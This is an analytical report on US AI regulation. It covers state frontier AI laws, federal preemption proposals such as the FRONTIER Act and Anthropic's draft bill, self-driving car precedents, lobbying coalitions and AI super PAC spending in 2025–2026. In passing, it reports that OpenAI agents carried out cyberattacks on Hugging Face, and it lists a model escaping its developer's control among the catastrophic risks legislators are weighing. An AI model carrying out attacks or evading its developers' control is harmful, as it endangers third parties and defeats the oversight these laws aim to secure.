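States also disagreed about how to attract companies. Ohio promised them help and investment in its roads. Virginia hoped that having no specific rules would attract them, according to CSIS's *AI Strategies and Autonomous Vehicles Development*. Nevada officials thought a clear law would, and one told the Las Vegas Sun that Daimler had brought its self-driving truck there because of regulation, after problems in Europe. But Bryant Walker Smith doubted that passing a law had increased testing anywhere. Arizona's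 dry weather may also have attracted companies, and its transportation department mentioned the climate when it invited more to come.

The Uber episode, which involved 16 cars, is the clearest case of a company moving because of a rule. States may have given up some oversight to attract tests that companies would have run there anyway.

### Threats to leave over AI laws

AI companies have given similar warnings. In an August 2024 letter opposing SB 1047, OpenAI said the bill could lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave California. Scott Wiener replied that this made no sense because the bill applied to any company doing business in the state, wherever it was headquartered. He added that the industry had also predicted an exodus over California's privacy law, and that the exodus never happened.

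In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would try to comply with the EU's AI Act but would stop operating in the EU if it could not. Two days later, he said OpenAI had no plans to leave. The EU later adopted binding duties for models, and OpenAI continued to operate there.

These threats are hard to take literally, but they may still have worked, because legislators cannot know in advance whether a company is bluffing. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, but he gave other reasons in his veto message, so we cannot tell how much the fear of losing companies mattered.

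Governor Kathy Hochul replaced much of a stricter New York bill with California's text before it became law, but competition for developers is an unlikely explanation. The original bill covered models that companies deployed in New York as well as those they developed there, so weakening it gave OpenAI no reason to move its offices from San Francisco. Lobbying and the wish to avoid conflicting state laws explain the change better. New York and Illinois also made the shared template somewhat stricter in places, which is closer to Vogel's prediction than to a race to the bottom, although California's own standard was modest.

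In July 2025, more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked the EU to postpone important parts of the AI Act for two years. The European Commission refused, but that November it proposed delaying the rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring, by up to 16 months, from August 2026 to December 2027. It pointed out that the technical standards companies needed in order to comply were not ready, and also presented the change as a way to make Europe more competitive.

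This delay would do little to lure American developers, because the Act applies to anyone who sells in the EU. It would mainly help companies that build or use AI for high-risk purposes in Europe, many of them European. The Commission left the main duties for general-purpose models in place, so the largest developers gained least from it. Fear of falling behind can evidently weaken a rule even when no company is threatening to move.

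### The argument from China

Competition with China allows a company to argue against rules without threatening to leave. This argument predates the frontier AI laws. In a 2021 report paid for by the robotaxi company Cruise, CSIS suggested that China's central direction might give it an advantage while differing state rules slowed American companies down. But three of the seven companies that then held California permits for driverless testing were Chinese, even though California's rules were among the strictest of any state.

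The argument has become far more prominent for AI. Abiri quotes OpenAI's March 2025 warning to the White House of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". Google told the same inquiry that policy would determine the outcome of a global competition. A month earlier, Vice President JD Vance said in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off.

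Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win, and argues that this belief depends on three assumptions.

- *A lead will last.* Abiri notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, so a country that gives up safety for speed may keep the advantage only briefly.
- *Rules slow companies down.* He replies that clear rules can reduce uncertainty and encourage investment. Much of the research on this concerns environmental law, where one review found that the effects on competitiveness were generally small.
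- *A faster country is a safer one.* He thinks weaker rules would spread dangerous abilities, such as help with biological weapons, to enemies as well as friends.

A supporter of deregulation could use his point about the shrinking gap to argue that, if China is only months behind, America must avoid even a short delay. The disagreement is about whether a lead of a few months could be decisive. It could be if AI soon speeds up its own development, because a small lead might then grow instead of disappearing. But that acceleration would also make an accident more dangerous, so the possibility of it doesn't clearly favour weaker rules.

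The argument also has to be about particular rules, because a ban on releasing certain models could delay a company by months, while publishing a safety framework it has already written could not. China also regulates AI, and since 2023 has required security assessments for many chatbots before the public can use them.

Two countries can get stuck in the same way as East and West, and escaping is harder for them. Congress can impose a common rule on two American states, but the United States and China would have to agree on one.

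### Where a rule applies

A company has much more choice about where it tests self-driving cars than about where its customers live. Uber could avoid California's testing rules by sending its cars to Arizona, but a company that wants to serve passengers in San Francisco has to operate there. This may be why states competed so openly for tests and why California could keep stricter rules for service.

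The difference matters even more for AI, because if a law applied only to models trained within a state, a developer could rent computers in another state and keep selling to the same customers. The EU avoids this by covering every company that puts a model on its market, wherever the company is based. Similarly, a developer that moved from San Francisco to Austin would still have been covered by SB 1047 unless it also gave up its business in California.

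Suppose that East and West, in the two-state example, each regulate every company that sells there. Loosening the rules then no longer attracts jobs, so each state keeps its $100 million, minus the expected cost of any accident. If the other state is strict, a state gets $100 million by staying strict and $60 million by loosening. If the other state is loose, it gets $60 million by staying strict and $20 million by loosening. Each state is therefore better off with strict rules whatever the other does.

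This works only if the market is worth keeping. A developer might stop selling in a small state rather than obey an expensive rule, but would find it much harder to abandon California or the EU. Companies can also hold back single products. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release in the EU a new model that could handle both images and text, and blamed unpredictable regulation there. Bradford's point about versions applies here, because training a frontier model costs so much that a developer is unlikely to do it twice to satisfy two governments. A rule about training can therefore affect every customer in the world, while a rule about features may affect only the version sold in one place.

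Some AI rules can't depend on where a model is sold, such as California's whistleblower protections and its requirement that developers summarize the risks from their internal models. A developer that moved its staff and computers abroad could still sell its public models in California, but the state would probably have a weaker claim to information about its internal ones.

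## Who wants federal law to override state AI laws, and on what terms?

The largest American AI developers, their investors and the Trump administration have pressed for federal law to override state AI laws. In 2025 Congress considered overriding the state laws without replacing their requirements with any federal ones. The 2026 bills would require much more of the companies, and some groups that rejected the first 2026 bill now support its successor.

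### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill with a clause that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the clause covered laws that limit, restrict or regulate AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, but spared laws that make AI easier to deploy. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, points out that such a moratorium differs from ordinary preemption because it suspends states' authority only temporarily and needs no federal standard in its place.

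The consumer group Public Citizen counted at least 200 state laws that the moratorium would have blocked, according to Bloomberg Government's *State Policymakers On Guard Against Future Federal AI Preemption* (2025). These laws included rules on self-driving vehicles, so the moratorium might have overridden state vehicle rules that the 2017 bills in Congress had failed to remove. An analysis published by the Senate Commerce Committee found that states could still have punished people for spreading deepfakes, but that victims of sexual deepfakes would have lost state laws that let them sue.

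The Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft were urging senators to pass the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed it in the New York Times. Forty state attorneys general from both parties and 17 Republican governors also opposed it. Negotiators cut the moratorium to five years, but on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill.

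A budget bill can pass the Senate without votes from the minority party, so Republicans could have kept the moratorium if they had agreed among themselves. Whittaker's *Tech Policy 2026 Look Ahead* calls preemption the party's biggest internal divide on technology, because Republican states were writing AI laws too.

### The executive order of December 2025

Supporters tried again in Congress later that year and failed, and President Trump then signed an executive order. Because a president cannot cancel a state law by order, Trump instructed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and told officials to draft a preemption law for Congress. A law firm newsletter on JD Supra calls the result "managed conflict", in which states keep their authority in theory while federal agencies dispute it.

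The clearest result so far came in Colorado, where a lawsuit challenged a state law on discrimination by AI systems. *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung 2026) reports that Colorado's attorney general agreed to pause enforcement on the day the Justice Department intervened, and that the court blocked enforcement entirely three days later. Legislators then replaced the law with a narrower one. They had already postponed the original once, so the lawsuit may only have hastened a retreat. The case also didn't test laws such as California's SB 53, which deal with catastrophic risks rather than discrimination.

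In March 2026 the White House published its outline for a national AI law, and Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, released her own draft. Both were meant to prevent a patchwork of state laws, but they differed on liability and preemption, according to Proskauer's *White House AI Framework Stakes Out National Policy Position*. Neither could pass the Senate without Democratic votes.

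### Obernolte and Trahan offer a trade

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had supported the moratorium, spent months looking for a Democrat to join him on a preemption bill. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, reports that Lori Trahan of Massachusetts joined him because of Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking ability that Anthropic announced in April 2026. On 4 June the two released a 269-page draft, the Great American AI Act.

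Their draft would have turned much of the shared state template into federal law. It would also have required developers with annual revenue above $500 million to hire a licensed outside auditor within a year and every six months after that. The auditor would have judged both whether the company had obeyed the law and whether its precautions were adequate. Fines could have reached $1 million a day. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal office that tests AI models, would have received $100 million a year and become a regulator.

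In exchange, states would have been barred for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. Trahan's office said the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", but Roll Call pointed out that the draft did not distinguish this from preempting them.

It was much less clear what else the clause would displace. Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI, expected courts to look at what a state law did and not just at its wording. The Supreme Court did this in *National Meat Association v. Harris*, a case about a California ban on selling meat from certain mistreated pigs. Federal law barred states from regulating how slaughterhouses operate, and the Court held that the sales ban in effect did so. A state law on how chatbots treat children might be displaced for the same reason if a company could obey it only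 by retraining its model, because the draft counted training as development.

Brad Carson, who heads the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), called federal preemption of state AI laws a "generational mistake". Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project told the Washington Examiner that the draft bill "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling" (*The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*). Bullock considered the draft the best federal framework proposed so far, but thought it would do more harm than good unless its sponsors narrowed the override.

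In July they introduced the frontier provisions as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would bar states from imposing new duties on developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, and incident reports. Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the targets. States could still regulate how people use AI, protect minors and set rules for their own purchases. California's whistleblower protections would probably remain in force too, because they fall outside the three areas.

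The July bill would take less authority from the states than the June draft, but perhaps permanently, because its summary gives no expiry date. The June draft's limits on the states would have ended after three years.

The sponsors also changed which developers have which obligations. The bill defines "large" developers as those with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending over three years. They must publish a safety framework that meets federal minimum requirements and have an auditor check their compliance with the law each year. Unlike SB 53's revenue threshold, this test would cover a company that spends heavily on training before it earns much.

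Under the July bill, only "very large" developers, those with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion, would need continuous outside assessment of whether their precautions are good enough. The June draft would also have subjected a company with revenue of $2 billion to outside assessment of its precautions.

The biggest addition was a power for the Secretary of Commerce to suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding an imminent risk of catastrophe. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewal only on a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. A developer that disobeyed an order could face penalties of $10 million a day.

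The new terms won over some critics. Rep. Lori Trahan announced that Public Knowledge, a consumer group, now supported the bill because the narrower clause met its main concern. Nat Purser of AVERI, an organisation that works on AI auditing, also had concerns about the June draft but called the new version the strongest AI safety proposal to date. ARI was only partly satisfied, and titled its statement *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (ARI, 2026).

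### The Senate's duty of care

In September Reuters reported that three senators were drafting another bill: John Thune, the Republican majority leader, Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. Under the terms summarised in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care, meaning they would have to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block certain models it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would override state AI laws, but the senators had not published a text that would show which ones.

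The senators' proposal would restore the kind of duty that SB 1047 contained and SB 53 lacks. The senators had not yet settled who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers must work with government experts to verify and test their models.

In late October, Newsquawk (2026) relayed a Punchbowl report that the three had been close to proposing the bill when disagreements with Anthropic put the agreement on hold. If that is right, one developer had enough influence to delay a bill that the Senate majority leader was helping to write.

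### Anthropic's draft

In June, Anthropic told Congress not to block state AI laws unless it passed a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks (Sunil, 2026, *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations*). On 16 October, Politico published a bill that the company had been quietly showing to congressional offices. The bill would have overridden some state laws, and safety advocates did not think it was rigorous.

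Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes a draft bill under which the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm on the scale that SB 53 calls catastrophic. The risk also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The draft bill's important differences from the FRONTIER Act were in who could act on that danger and how.

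| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | Need a federal licence | Only register with the Commerce Department |
| Who pays them | The developer hires them | The developer may pay, if the fee doesn't depend on the result |
| Warning of imminent danger | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Stopping a model | The Secretary of Commerce issues an order, which the developer can then challenge | The government must first persuade a court |

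The last row matters most. If a court needed ten days to hear the case, the model could be offline for that time under the FRONTIER Act, and the company would lose the revenue if the alarm was false. The model would stay available under Anthropic's draft, so the public would bear the harm if the alarm was real.

Anthropic had a recent reason to want a judge involved. On 12 June the Commerce Department had used export controls to bar the company from letting foreign nationals use its model Fable 5, which in practice forced it to withdraw the model from everyone. Bullock describes this as a scramble that relied on powers not designed for AI and gave the company no due process. The FRONTIER Act would also prevent a repeat, because federal officials could restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophe only through the Act's emergency orders, but it would leave them a faster way to act.

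In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) argued that Anthropic's draft bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and arguably made it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the company had only put its published ideas into legislative language at lawmakers' request, and that the draft left out some things it wanted. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) was not reassured, because he thought a draft that a company circulates becomes the starting point for negotiation. The history of Nevada's first self-driving law supports this concern.

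According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, Anthropic conceded that the bill's wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. The change would address one complaint, but not those about unlicensed evaluators or the need to go to court first.

### The proposals side by side

In November, members of the House made proposals that would set a federal minimum and let states keep stricter laws. The other bills would stop states from going further than federal law on at least some subjects.

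| Proposal | What it would override | For how long | Federal duty in its place | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | Most state laws that restrict AI | Ten years, later five | None | The Senate removed it, 99 to 1 |
| Executive order, December 2025 | Nothing directly; officials challenge state laws in court | No set term | None | In effect |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | State laws that specifically regulate model development | Three years | Safety frameworks, incident reports, audits every six months | A draft; the FRONTIER Act took over its frontier provisions |
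| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | State duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports | No expiry date in the summary | Frameworks, yearly audits, continuous assessment of the largest developers, emergency orders | In House committees |
| Senate draft, September 2026 | State AI laws, with the scope unpublished | Unpublished | Duty of care; power to block models | Reportedly on hold since October |
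| Anthropic's draft, October 2026 | Some state AI laws | Wording under revision | Outside evaluations; blocking through a court | Not introduced |
| House proposals, November 2026 | No stricter state law | Not applicable | A minimum that states may exceed | Not passed |

### Who moved, and who didn't

OpenAI has changed its demands more than once. In March 2025 it asked the White House for relief from state AI bills in exchange for voluntary cooperation with the federal government. By 2026 it had endorsed the template that California, New York and Illinois share, and was also calling for a federal law. It still wants one national standard, but now accepts that it will contain binding duties.

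Google asked the same White House inquiry to support federal preemption of state laws on frontier models. The Financial Times listed Google and Meta among the companies lobbying for the moratorium, which would have given them more than any of the later bills would. Economic theory can explain this, since a company should prefer no rule to a uniform one unless the uniform rule hurts its rivals more than it hurts the company.

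Anthropic has been more consistent in principle than its critics say. It opposed the moratorium, endorsed SB 53 two months after the Senate rejected the moratorium, and has since said it would accept an override in exchange for a strong enough federal law. Its position became harder to defend once it wrote down what it considered strong enough.

Investors have mostly argued that state laws would hurt the US in its competition with China. Josh Vlasto co-founded Leading the Future, a political committee that Andreessen Horowitz helps fund. He said of state laws, "It's going to slow us in the race against China" (BusinessGhana's *The race to regulate AI sparks shutdown*). Start-ups have joined large companies in complaining about a patchwork of state laws. Many start-ups would have gained from the moratorium, which covered laws on hiring tools, chatbots and many other products that small companies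 sell. They have far less to gain from the FRONTIER Act, because the frontier laws it would displace hardly affect them.

The White House changed its position more than most companies did. It spent 2025 trying to remove state AI laws and dismissing the risks they addressed. Two months after Anthropic announced Mythos, Trump signed an order setting up voluntary government tests of new models, and Bullock reports that officials were considering mandatory licences.

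State officials have changed their positions the least. Legislators told Bloomberg Government after the moratorium's defeat that they expected another attempt, and governors of both parties have kept defending their states' laws. Under the FRONTIER Act, state attorneys general could not write rules stricter than the federal ones, but those who opt in would receive the companies' audit and incident reports and could sue to enforce the federal rules.

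Some advocates oppose giving up state laws in exchange for a federal standard. The AI Now Institute's *Resist Industry-Written Federal Standards* warns that a weak federal standard would work like a moratorium, because it would block stricter state laws while adding little protection of its own. That fairly describes Congress's 2017 vehicle bills. It fits the FRONTIER Act less well, since the act would let officials stop a model and would require outside audits, which California and New York do not require. But the act leaves much to rules the Commerce Department would still have to write.

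### The case for one national rule

Different state laws can make a company do the same work several times. If ten states each required their own audit at $5 million a year (an invented figure), the $50 million total would be 0.1% of revenue for a developer earning $50 billion, but more than 8% for one earning $600 million. A single national audit would therefore help a middle-sized developer most, and might make the market more competitive.

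So far, though, only Illinois requires an audit, and the three frontier laws are nearly identical. Where they differ, as on the deadline for reporting incidents, a company can meet the stricter rule everywhere. The patchwork argument is stronger for the hundreds of other AI laws, which cover subjects from hiring to deepfakes, but the FRONTIER Act would leave most of those alone. For frontier models, the main worry is that future laws might conflict. Congress could resolve conflicts when they arise, but companies would face them until it did.

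A second argument for federal override is that a state's AI law can affect people in other states, who have no vote there. A version published in Lawfare separates rules on building a model from rules on using one. A school district's policy on when teachers may use AI affects that district, but a rule on training can affect customers everywhere. California's legislature can then in effect decide which models Texans may use.

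One state's AI law can affect people in other states. This is a good argument for federal involvement, but it can support either a floor or a ceiling on how strict state laws are. If a carelessly built model helped someone release a biological weapon, the disease would spread beyond the state with the weak law. A federal floor would protect every state from that danger, but only a ceiling would also protect Texans from California's caution. The choice depends on whether weak state laws or overly strict ones worry you more.

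Bullock mainly argues that the federal government can do things states can't. Illinois's audit law requires only that auditors be competent and follow accepted practice. The companies being audited choose and pay them, so he expects auditors to compete to cause the least trouble. A federal agency could license auditors, ban conflicts of interest and revoke the licences of those who approve everything. He also cites xAI, which complies with California's SB 53 by publishing a framework that describes its precautions briefly and in general terms, and the state has no realistic way to demand a better one.

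This only works if the agency does its job. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes this point about a proposed federal test before release. CAISI could not block a model under the proposal, and a developer could release it anyway if the test ran past a deadline, so an understaffed office would do little to stop a release. Bullock himself notes that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has generally been sceptical of AI safety concerns. Federal expertise is a reason for federal duties, which Congress could create without removing those the states impose.

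The FRONTIER Act combines preemption with duties for political reasons. Obernolte and his party want preemption, and a bill with duties alone would have had little chance in a Republican Congress. Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic co-sponsor, defended the act as imperfect but able to pass (Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026)).

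### The case for leaving states free

States have passed three frontier AI laws since September 2025, and Congress has passed none. If Congress overrides the states and then fails to update its own law, the country could be stuck with a law based on what legislators understood in 2026. Bullock considers this the most serious flaw in the June draft. He thinks the existing state laws matter less than those states would pass from 2027 to 2029 if Congress didn't override them, when models will be more capable and legislators may accept duties they now reject.

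An expiry date, like the one five senators sought for the AV START Act, would make companies come back and bargain for a national rule. But three years is a long time in AI, and three years from June 2026 would have covered the period that worried Bullock. The FRONTIER Act instead relies on rulemaking. Officials could raise the minimum requirements for safety frameworks as they learned more, without a new statute, but they could also choose not to.

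States can also correct their own mistakes and each other's. Illinois added the audits that California had dropped, and if they prove useless, other states needn't copy them. A mistake in federal law would apply everywhere. CSIS describes the states as laboratories for this reason, but it also finds that the strictest bills failed and that the ones that became law mostly mirror what companies already did. No state has enacted a ban on releasing dangerous models, so no state's experience shows how one would work.

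The companies' objections weakened the laws in California and New York too, so state power is a less reliable safeguard against a captured Congress than its advocates tend to suggest. The better argument for state power is that a company has to win in every large state to avoid a strict rule, but would have to win only once under a federal ceiling.

Online privacy is a discouraging precedent for both sides. Business groups have long sought a national privacy law that would override stricter state ones. Biometric Update's *AI regulation set to become US midterm battleground* points out that Congress has never resolved whether such a law should set a minimum that states can exceed or a limit that they can't. Companies still face differing state laws, and people in states without a privacy law still lack protection.

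### After the November elections

Democrats won both chambers in November and take control in January 2027. Republicans will then no longer be able to put an override of state AI laws in a budget bill and pass it alone, as they tried to do with the moratorium. Democrats won't be able to legislate alone either. According to LawAI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws*, Republicans needed seven Democrats to reach 60 votes in the outgoing Senate. In the new Senate, Democrats will need Republican votes, and then either Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

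But Democrats will decide which bills get a hearing. That should favour federal minimum standards over caps on what states can require. Trahan will be in the majority and Obernolte in the minority. A commission of House Democrats had already said that the June draft "does not meet the enormity of the moment". *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) expects differing state laws to continue, but says the new Congress could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight. Leicht thinks the best chance to pass something is just after the midterms, before the next primaries begin.

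In September, before the vote, ten members of both parties asked House leaders to act at once after OpenAI agents carried out cyberattacks on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026)). The leaders did not bring the FRONTIER Act to the floor, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that it has been in committee since 23 July. Unless both chambers pass it before this Congress ends in January, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to introduce it again. Trump's executive order has no such deadline, so the Justice Department can keep challenging state laws while the new Congress decides what to do.

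## How do lobbying coalitions and political money work, and what do they achieve?

Companies that disagree about one rule often lobby together for another. In April 2016 Google, Ford, Volvo, Uber and Lyft founded the Self-Driving Coalition for Safer Streets. Their spokesman, former NHTSA head David Strickland, called for one clear set of federal standards. The members expected to compete for the same passengers, but fifty different sets of state rules would have burdened them all.

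In 2017, the coalition opposed General Motors' attempt to spread Michigan's SAVE Act to other states. The coalition became the Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association (AVIA) in 2022, and General Motors is now a member. AVIA's chief executive gave a Senate committee a list of 33 members (Farrah 2026, *Hit the Road, Mac*). The list includes Ford, Honda, Waymo, Zoox, Uber, Lyft, Amazon and several developers of driverless trucks, but not Tesla.

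### What rivals can ask for together

A trade association can only ask for things that its important members all want, or at least don't mind. To use invented numbers, suppose a national self-driving law would be worth $30 million to Waymo and $20 million to Uber. Both have a reason to pay for a campaign. Now add a clause that requires robotaxi services to offer human drivers too, which is worth another $40 million to Uber but costs Waymo $60 million. Waymo would now suffer a net loss of $30 million from the law, so it would leave. Uber does better to lobby for the clause separately from the association.

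Uber did much the same in 2026. It pressed for mixed networks in New Jersey and Washington, D.C., against Waymo's opposition, while both companies belonged to AVIA. Farrah asked the Senate for a federal framework that would settle questions of "design, construction, and performance", the same three terms the House used in 2017 for what states could no longer regulate. He also warned that if Congress did not pass one, it would leave the states in charge and help China.

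AVIA has more trouble taking a position on driver assistance. It defines an autonomous vehicle as one at Level 4 or 5, and Farrah told senators that driver-assistance technology "is not autonomous driving". This distinction protects the members' reputation when somebody crashes a car while using driver assistance. But Ford and General Motors sell driver-assistance systems, so the association would probably find it hard to ask for strict rules on them.

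Members are also judged by each other's safety records. All three comparisons of crash or claim rates in the testimony concern Waymo's cars, and one is Waymo's own study. A new member benefits from those figures in Congress without having driven the miles. One developer's crash can also hurt the others, as happened when Uber's test car killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018.

In November 2025 AVIA helped form a wider alliance, United for Autonomy, which brought together the US Chamber of Commerce, the American Trucking Associations, the National Federation of the Blind, the United Spinal Association and other disability groups. People who can't drive have their own reason to want driverless cars. In "bootleggers and Baptists" terms, the disability groups are the Baptists, and nothing suggests that their support is insincere.

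### Unions, trial lawyers and safety groups

The opposing alliance is just as mixed. Unions want to protect human drivers' jobs, trial lawyers want injured people to be able to sue, and safety groups want tests and standards before companies remove the driver. All three helped stop the AV START Act in 2018. Opponents have an easier task than sponsors because they only have to agree that a bill should fail, not on what should replace it.

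In January 2026 New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, proposed allowing commercial robotaxis outside New York City. Transport unions and taxi drivers campaigned against the plan, and she dropped it in February because the legislature did not support it. In Washington, D.C., unions opposed the bill that a council committee rejected in November, even though its sponsor had added retraining money and bargaining rights for drivers. Those concessions could not satisfy members who wanted no robotaxis at all, though they might have satisfied a union that wanted better terms.

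It is hard to say how much the unions contributed to either defeat, because New York's legislators may have had their own doubts and Uber also opposed the Washington bill.

Trial lawyers seem to get more blame for holding up driverless cars than their public role justifies. *Why are trial lawyers blocking robot cars?* (Carney, 2026), an opinion column, calls them the biggest obstacle to safer cars because they profit when people get hurt. Fewer crashes would mean fewer clients, but when a driverless car does crash, lawyers can sue a wealthy company, which is a much better defendant than an ordinary motorist. In California in 2012 and in the Senate in 2018, the lawyers fought over clauses on who could be sued and where. This suggests that a company could win some of them over by giving up forced arbitration, whereas the Teamsters (the main truck drivers' union) would want much more.

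Unions can help delay a technology even when the bills they support are vetoed, as happened with self-driving trucks in California. The legislature voted in 2023 and again in 2024 to require a human in heavy self-driving trucks, but Governor Newsom vetoed both bills. California was the only state that still banned such trucks from its roads, partly because of union objections, until its DMV adopted rules to allow them in April 2026.

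The Teamsters sued the California DMV and other agencies in August over the state's rules for self-driving trucks. The union calls the rules "an existential threat" to hundreds of thousands of jobs (DiFeliciantonio, *Teamsters sue California over self-driving truck rules*, 2026). It argues that the administration introduced them improperly and asks the court to stop the DMV from enforcing them. The industry responds that driverless trucks would save lives and ease a shortage of drivers (*Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules*, 2026).

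A court would normally decide whether the DMV followed the law when it wrote the rules, and would leave politicians to judge the value of the jobs. A suit can still be worth bringing for the delay, because California elected a new governor in November and the next administration may be friendlier to the union than Newsom's was.

### Two networks of AI money

AI companies and their investors have gone further than the carmakers by spending heavily on elections. They work mainly through super PACs, American political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not give money to candidates or coordinate their spending with them. They follow the model of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, which in 2024 opposed the industry's critics and supported its allies in both parties.

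Leading the Future, the largest AI super PAC network, began in August 2025. It supports light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state laws. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, each gave it $25 million. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are also among the biggest donors. The Texas Tribune (2026) also lists Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir.

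Estimates of Leading the Future's funds depend on what one counts. In April it announced that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Two months later, Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) reported that Leading the Future had raised more than $75 million.

Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded the rival network, Public First, to support stronger safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to a related non-profit, Public First Action, which opposes federal attempts to freeze state laws without adequate federal protection in their place. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found, in an analysis of federal filings, that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the super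 PAC network $1 million. It also reports that Anthropic barred the non-profit from spending the company's gift on elections. That condition may matter less than it seems, because the gift can pay for other work and free up other donors' money for elections.

The networks differ less than their advertisements suggest. Both accept some rules and want to protect children online. They disagree mainly over how far federal law should displace state law, and neither takes an absolute position on that.

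Some donors act separately. Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire, funds You Can Push Back, which focuses on AI regulation. The Guardrails Alliance describes itself as a group of workers and activists who want stronger rules.

Meta set up its own committees, including the American Technology Excellence Project, which supports state candidates of either party, and another that covers California. The New York Times reported in February 2026 that the company planned to spend $65 million on state elections, beginning in Texas and Illinois. Because Meta funds its own committees, it doesn't have to agree on candidates with OpenAI's president or anyone else. State legislatures are a logical target because they have passed most of the AI laws that companies complain about, and $1 million goes much further in a state race than in a US Senate race.

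### The fight over Alex Bores

The most expensive contest was the June Democratic primary for New York's 12th Congressional District, in Manhattan. One candidate, Alex Bores, had sponsored New York's RAISE Act as a state legislator. Stan reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Sledge gives a slightly lower total of $21.3 million for the two networks, out of $50.7 million they spent on all the year's primaries.

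Bores finished second after Leading the Future attacked him, as the super PAC would have hoped. But his side had spent nearly twice as much as the side opposing him, and the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) quotes an observer, Calvin, who noticed that Leading the Future did not celebrate and concluded, "I think they know they were not responsible for it".

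The attack may still have affected other politicians. A legislator thinking about sponsoring an AI bill now knows that it could bring $8 million in hostile advertising but also $15 million in support, so it isn't obvious whether she will be deterred or encouraged. The outcome in Utah was probably encouraging. The White House had pressed Doug Fiefia, a Republican, to drop his AI transparency bill, and he won his state senate race while criticising AI super PACs.

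### What happened in November

AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats over the whole cycle, according to a tracker that Stan cites. They became much more cautious after the summer. By late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races, Sledge calculated. The table shows some of the races where they took risks, mostly drawn from *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026).

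| Race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.1 million (White) or $4.8 million (Stan), from groups linked to Leading the Future, for Darline Graham, Republican | Lost |
| Michigan, Senate | Just over $1 million from Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group, for Mike Rogers, Republican | Lost |
| Maine, Senate | $810,000 from Alliance for a Better Future for Susan Collins, Republican | Lost |
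| Alabama, 2nd District | $960,000 from Public First for Rhett Marques, Republican, in the primary | Lost in November |
| North Carolina, 1st District | $509,000 from Leading the Future for Laurie Buckhout, Republican, in the primary; later $612,000 from the Guardrails Alliance against her | Lost in November |
| Colorado, 8th District | $600,000 from Public First against Gabe Evans, Republican; $977,000 from You Can Push Back for Manny Rutinel, Democrat, in the primary | Rutinel won |
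| Nebraska, Senate | $263,000 from Public First for Pete Ricketts, Republican, in the primary | Won |

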